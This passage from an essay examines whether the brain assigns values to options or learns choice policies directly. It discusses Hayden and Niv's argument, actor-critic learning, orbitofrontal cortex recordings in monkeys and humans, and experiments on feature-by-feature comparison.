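| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | 50 m² |
| Y | $1,080 | 60 m² |
| Z | $1,160 | 70 m² |

This person prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because in each pair the rents are close and the preferred flat is larger. But they prefer X to Z, because Z costs $160 more. Assigning a single value to each flat could not produce all three choices.

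Hayden and Niv point to a rule of this type, the priority heuristic, which compares options one feature at a time and stops when a feature decides the choice. It reproduces several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles. Decision by sampling and query theory also work without a stage that computes values. When people in experiments uncover information about options piece by piece, they tend to compare the options feature by feature instead of examining one option fully before moving to the next.

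A process like this can still produce signals that look like values. When a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features, and scouts for different sites then compete for supporters. The scouts' signals correlate weakly with how good a site is, even though no bee has added up the site's merits.

Hayden and Niv think many recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) have a similar explanation. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a preference than a fixed value. Neurons might also just identify the options. If a neuron fires at a different arbitrary rate for each of three juices, there is a one in three chance that the rates will rise or fall in order of value. This would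 explain why some neurons fire more for better options and others fire less. It is a weaker explanation for the economic choice experiments, where monkeys saw each juice in many different amounts.

### Learning what to do, but not what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns policies directly. Their main example is the actor-critic scheme. The critic stores a value for each situation, but none for the separate actions available in it. The actor stores only how strongly the animal tends towards each action. After every action, the critic's prediction error adjusts both.

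Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that tries them equally often gets 2.25 drops on average, so the critic learns to predict 2.25. The first action then produces an error of −1.25, the second −0.25, and the other two +0.75 each. The actor weakens the tendency to take each of the first two actions and strengthens the tendency to take each of the last two. As the animal's choices improve, the critic's prediction rises towards 3, and the error for the second action falls from −0.25 towards −1.

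The third and fourth actions are equally good, but the animal will probably try one of them more often by chance. That action is strengthened more, so the animal chooses it more. The actor's weights may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights produce the best possible choices, but they no longer show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

Removing the third action could distinguish this animal from one with cached values. An animal with cached values of 1, 2, 3 and 3 would immediately switch to the fourth action, whereas an animal with the final actor weights would have no reason to prefer any of the three that remained.

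Brain scans only partly support this scheme. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* found signals for the values of situations in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex of people who learned well. It also found signals there for the values of actions, which a pure actor-critic wouldn't need, but these passed only a weaker statistical threshold.

### Are human preferences policies?

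Hayden and Niv cite two experiments with people. In the first, by Li and Daw (2011), people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their choices suggested that they adjusted their tendencies to choose the two options in opposite directions, as a policy requires, since a stronger tendency towards one means a weaker tendency towards the other. Activity in the striatum followed the difference between the two payouts but not what people had expected, so it looked more like a signal for adjusting a policy than an error in a predicted value. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* also found a signal for the difference between payouts, but in that experiment the signal depended on what people expected, as a prediction error would. This suggests that people had learned how much better one option was than the other.

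The second experiment is from *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015). People learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and the other a 25% chance. In others, one gave a 25% chance of losing 50 cents and the other a 75% chance. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs.

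The poorer winning symbol was worth 12.5 cents on average and the better losing symbol −12.5 cents. Yet people chose the losing symbol more often, at least when they had seen the outcomes of both symbols in each pair during learning. Hayden and Niv see this as evidence for policies, because people had learned to choose the better losing symbol and to avoid the poorer winning one.

But Palminteri and colleagues reject that explanation. During training, people chose the better winning symbol about as often as the better losing one. If their later choices had reflected only these tendencies, they should have favoured the two equally, but they clearly preferred the winning symbol.

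The researchers propose that people store how each symbol compares with the average of its pair, which is +25 cents for the winning pair and −25 cents for the losing pair. Suppose people subtract 70% of that average, which is 17.5 cents for the winning pair and −17.5 cents for the losing pair. The poorer winning symbol is then worth 12.5 − 17.5 = −5 cents, the better losing symbol −12.5 + 17.5 = 5 cents, and the better winning symbol 37.5 − 17.5 = 20 cents. This gives the order people showed, and the first two numbers are close to the −4.8 and 4.9 that the researchers' model estimated.

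These are still cached values, but they are not values in Hayden and Niv's sense, because they depend on what each symbol was shown with. They also make it more plausible that rats choosing between familiar pellets in a new pairing had stored each pellet's worth relative to its usual alternatives.

### Testing for a common scale

Hayden and Niv propose a test that doesn't rely on preference alone. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond the same way to two 0.1 ml offers of juice presented together as to a single 0.2 ml offer. The combination has to be new, so that the animal can't have learned it as a separate item. Nobody appears to have published this exact test. Passing it wouldn't prove that a neuron represents value, since a neuron that represented the expected amount of juice would also pass.

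An earlier experiment comes close and avoids this weakness. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two juices. Some OFC signals were the same for bundles the monkeys liked equally, even though the amounts of the two juices differed. According to Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, responses were stronger for a preferred bundle even when it contained less of one juice. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, found comparable signals in people choosing between bundles of milkshakes.

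So these signals can't merely identify the juices or measure the amount of one of them. But the experimenters used the monkeys' choices to determine which bundles were equally good, so the signals could still represent preference. Equal responses to equally good bundles also don't show that a bundle worth twice as much produces twice the signal.

The common scale would have to cover more than drinks. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which questions whether such a scale exists, describes evidence that part of the OFC and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces. But Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that researchers have found value-related activity in many regions, even the primary visual cortex. If several regions estimate value in different ways, their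 estimates may conflict, and the brain would need some way to resolve the conflict other than reading a single scale.

Value may also appear in more than one form in the same region. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains put values on snacks. Activity at some OFC sites rose with the value of the snack on offer, while activity at others also depended on the values of earlier snacks.

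### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested whether OFC neurons encode the value of whole options. Two monkeys chose between sweet drinks, each represented by two bars on a screen. One bar showed how sweet the drink was, and the other showed the chance of getting it. For some colours a taller bar meant more, and for others it meant less.

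A monkey choosing between two drinks could add up each drink's scores for sweetness and chance, then compare the totals. Or it could compare the drinks on each feature first, then add the differences. If drink A scores 4 for sweetness and 2 for chance, drink B scores 2 and 5, and both features have equal weight, the totals are 6 and 7, so B wins by 1. The differences between A and B are +2 and −3, which add up to −1, so B again wins by 1. Both methods lead to the same choice, so we can't tell from the choices alone which one the monkey used.

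The colours helped to separate the two possibilities. The monkeys made more mistakes when opposite rules applied to the two sweetness bars or to the two chance bars, but not when they applied to the two bars of one drink. Their eyes also moved more often between bars for the same feature than between the bars of one drink. Both results suggest that the monkeys compared the drinks feature by feature.

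Of the 322 OFC neurons recorded, only about 10% represented both features of the chosen drink at any given time, and almost none represented both features of the other drink. Between 20 and 30% represented a single feature. The firing also depended on where the monkey looked. When it looked at a sweetness bar, firing tended to rise with how good that sweetness was and fall with how good the other drink's sweetness was. This pattern reversed about 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at the other sweetness bar.

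This is good evidence that the OFC compares features, though the gaze effects were modest, with no more than about 10% of neurons passing the statistical threshold at any moment. Signals for the combined value of the chosen drink appeared mainly late in the choice, and Perkins and Rich suggest that they reflect what the monkey expects to get rather than how it decides. They also suspect that some neurons earlier reported to compare whole options were actually comparing features.

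The monkeys' choices show that they weighed sweetness against chance when one drink was sweeter and the other more likely. The brain must make that trade-off somehow, even if it never assigns a total value to either drink. Comparing matching features also doesn't work for options that share none, such as a meal and a massage. Perkins and Rich note that the evidence for comparing whole options is stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

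### Changed outcomes and the need for a critic

The most obvious objection to choosing without values is that animals adjust to new conditions before they have tried any actions in them. A policy built from past actions can't explain why a rat stops pressing a lever for pellets as soon as the pellets have made it ill. Separate policies for hunger and fullness also wouldn't explain why the salt-deprived rats went straight to the salt lever, since they had never been short of salt before.

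This objection does not refute Hayden and Niv's narrower claim. A rat only needs to know that the pellets are now bad to stop pressing, and a monkey choosing between images for peanuts and M&M's only needs to know which food it currently prefers. Neither animal needs to give the food a number that could also be used to value something unrelated, such as a car.

Gradual changes in choice are harder to explain without something like a quantity. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys tired of one reward faster than another as they consumed both, and their choices between bundles changed to match. The responses of OFC neurons changed in the same way. A monkey that trades one reward against another at a shifting rate needs more than a list of good and bad foods, although a scale for only those two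 rewards would be enough.

A second objection is that a policy has to be learned, and the learning itself relies on stored values or on rewards expressed as numbers. The actor-critic scheme stores no values for actions, but the critic's estimate of how good a situation is counts as a cached value. Greenstreet and colleagues include a critic in their model, and it keeps its values even after repetition has come to control the choices. Other policy-learning methods can work without a critic, but they still need each reward as a number. If one action brings pellets and another brings sugar water, such a method can't properly adjust the tendency to take each action unless it can compare the rewards. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that these models assume a common scale of reward, but add that the scale needn't have all the properties economists expect.

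Values might therefore guide learning without guiding the choice itself, as Miller, Botvinick and colleagues concluded about the rat OFC. The neurons they recorded during the two-step game behaved roughly like a critic. But the rats also planned, so a critic and a fixed policy would not be enough to explain their choices.
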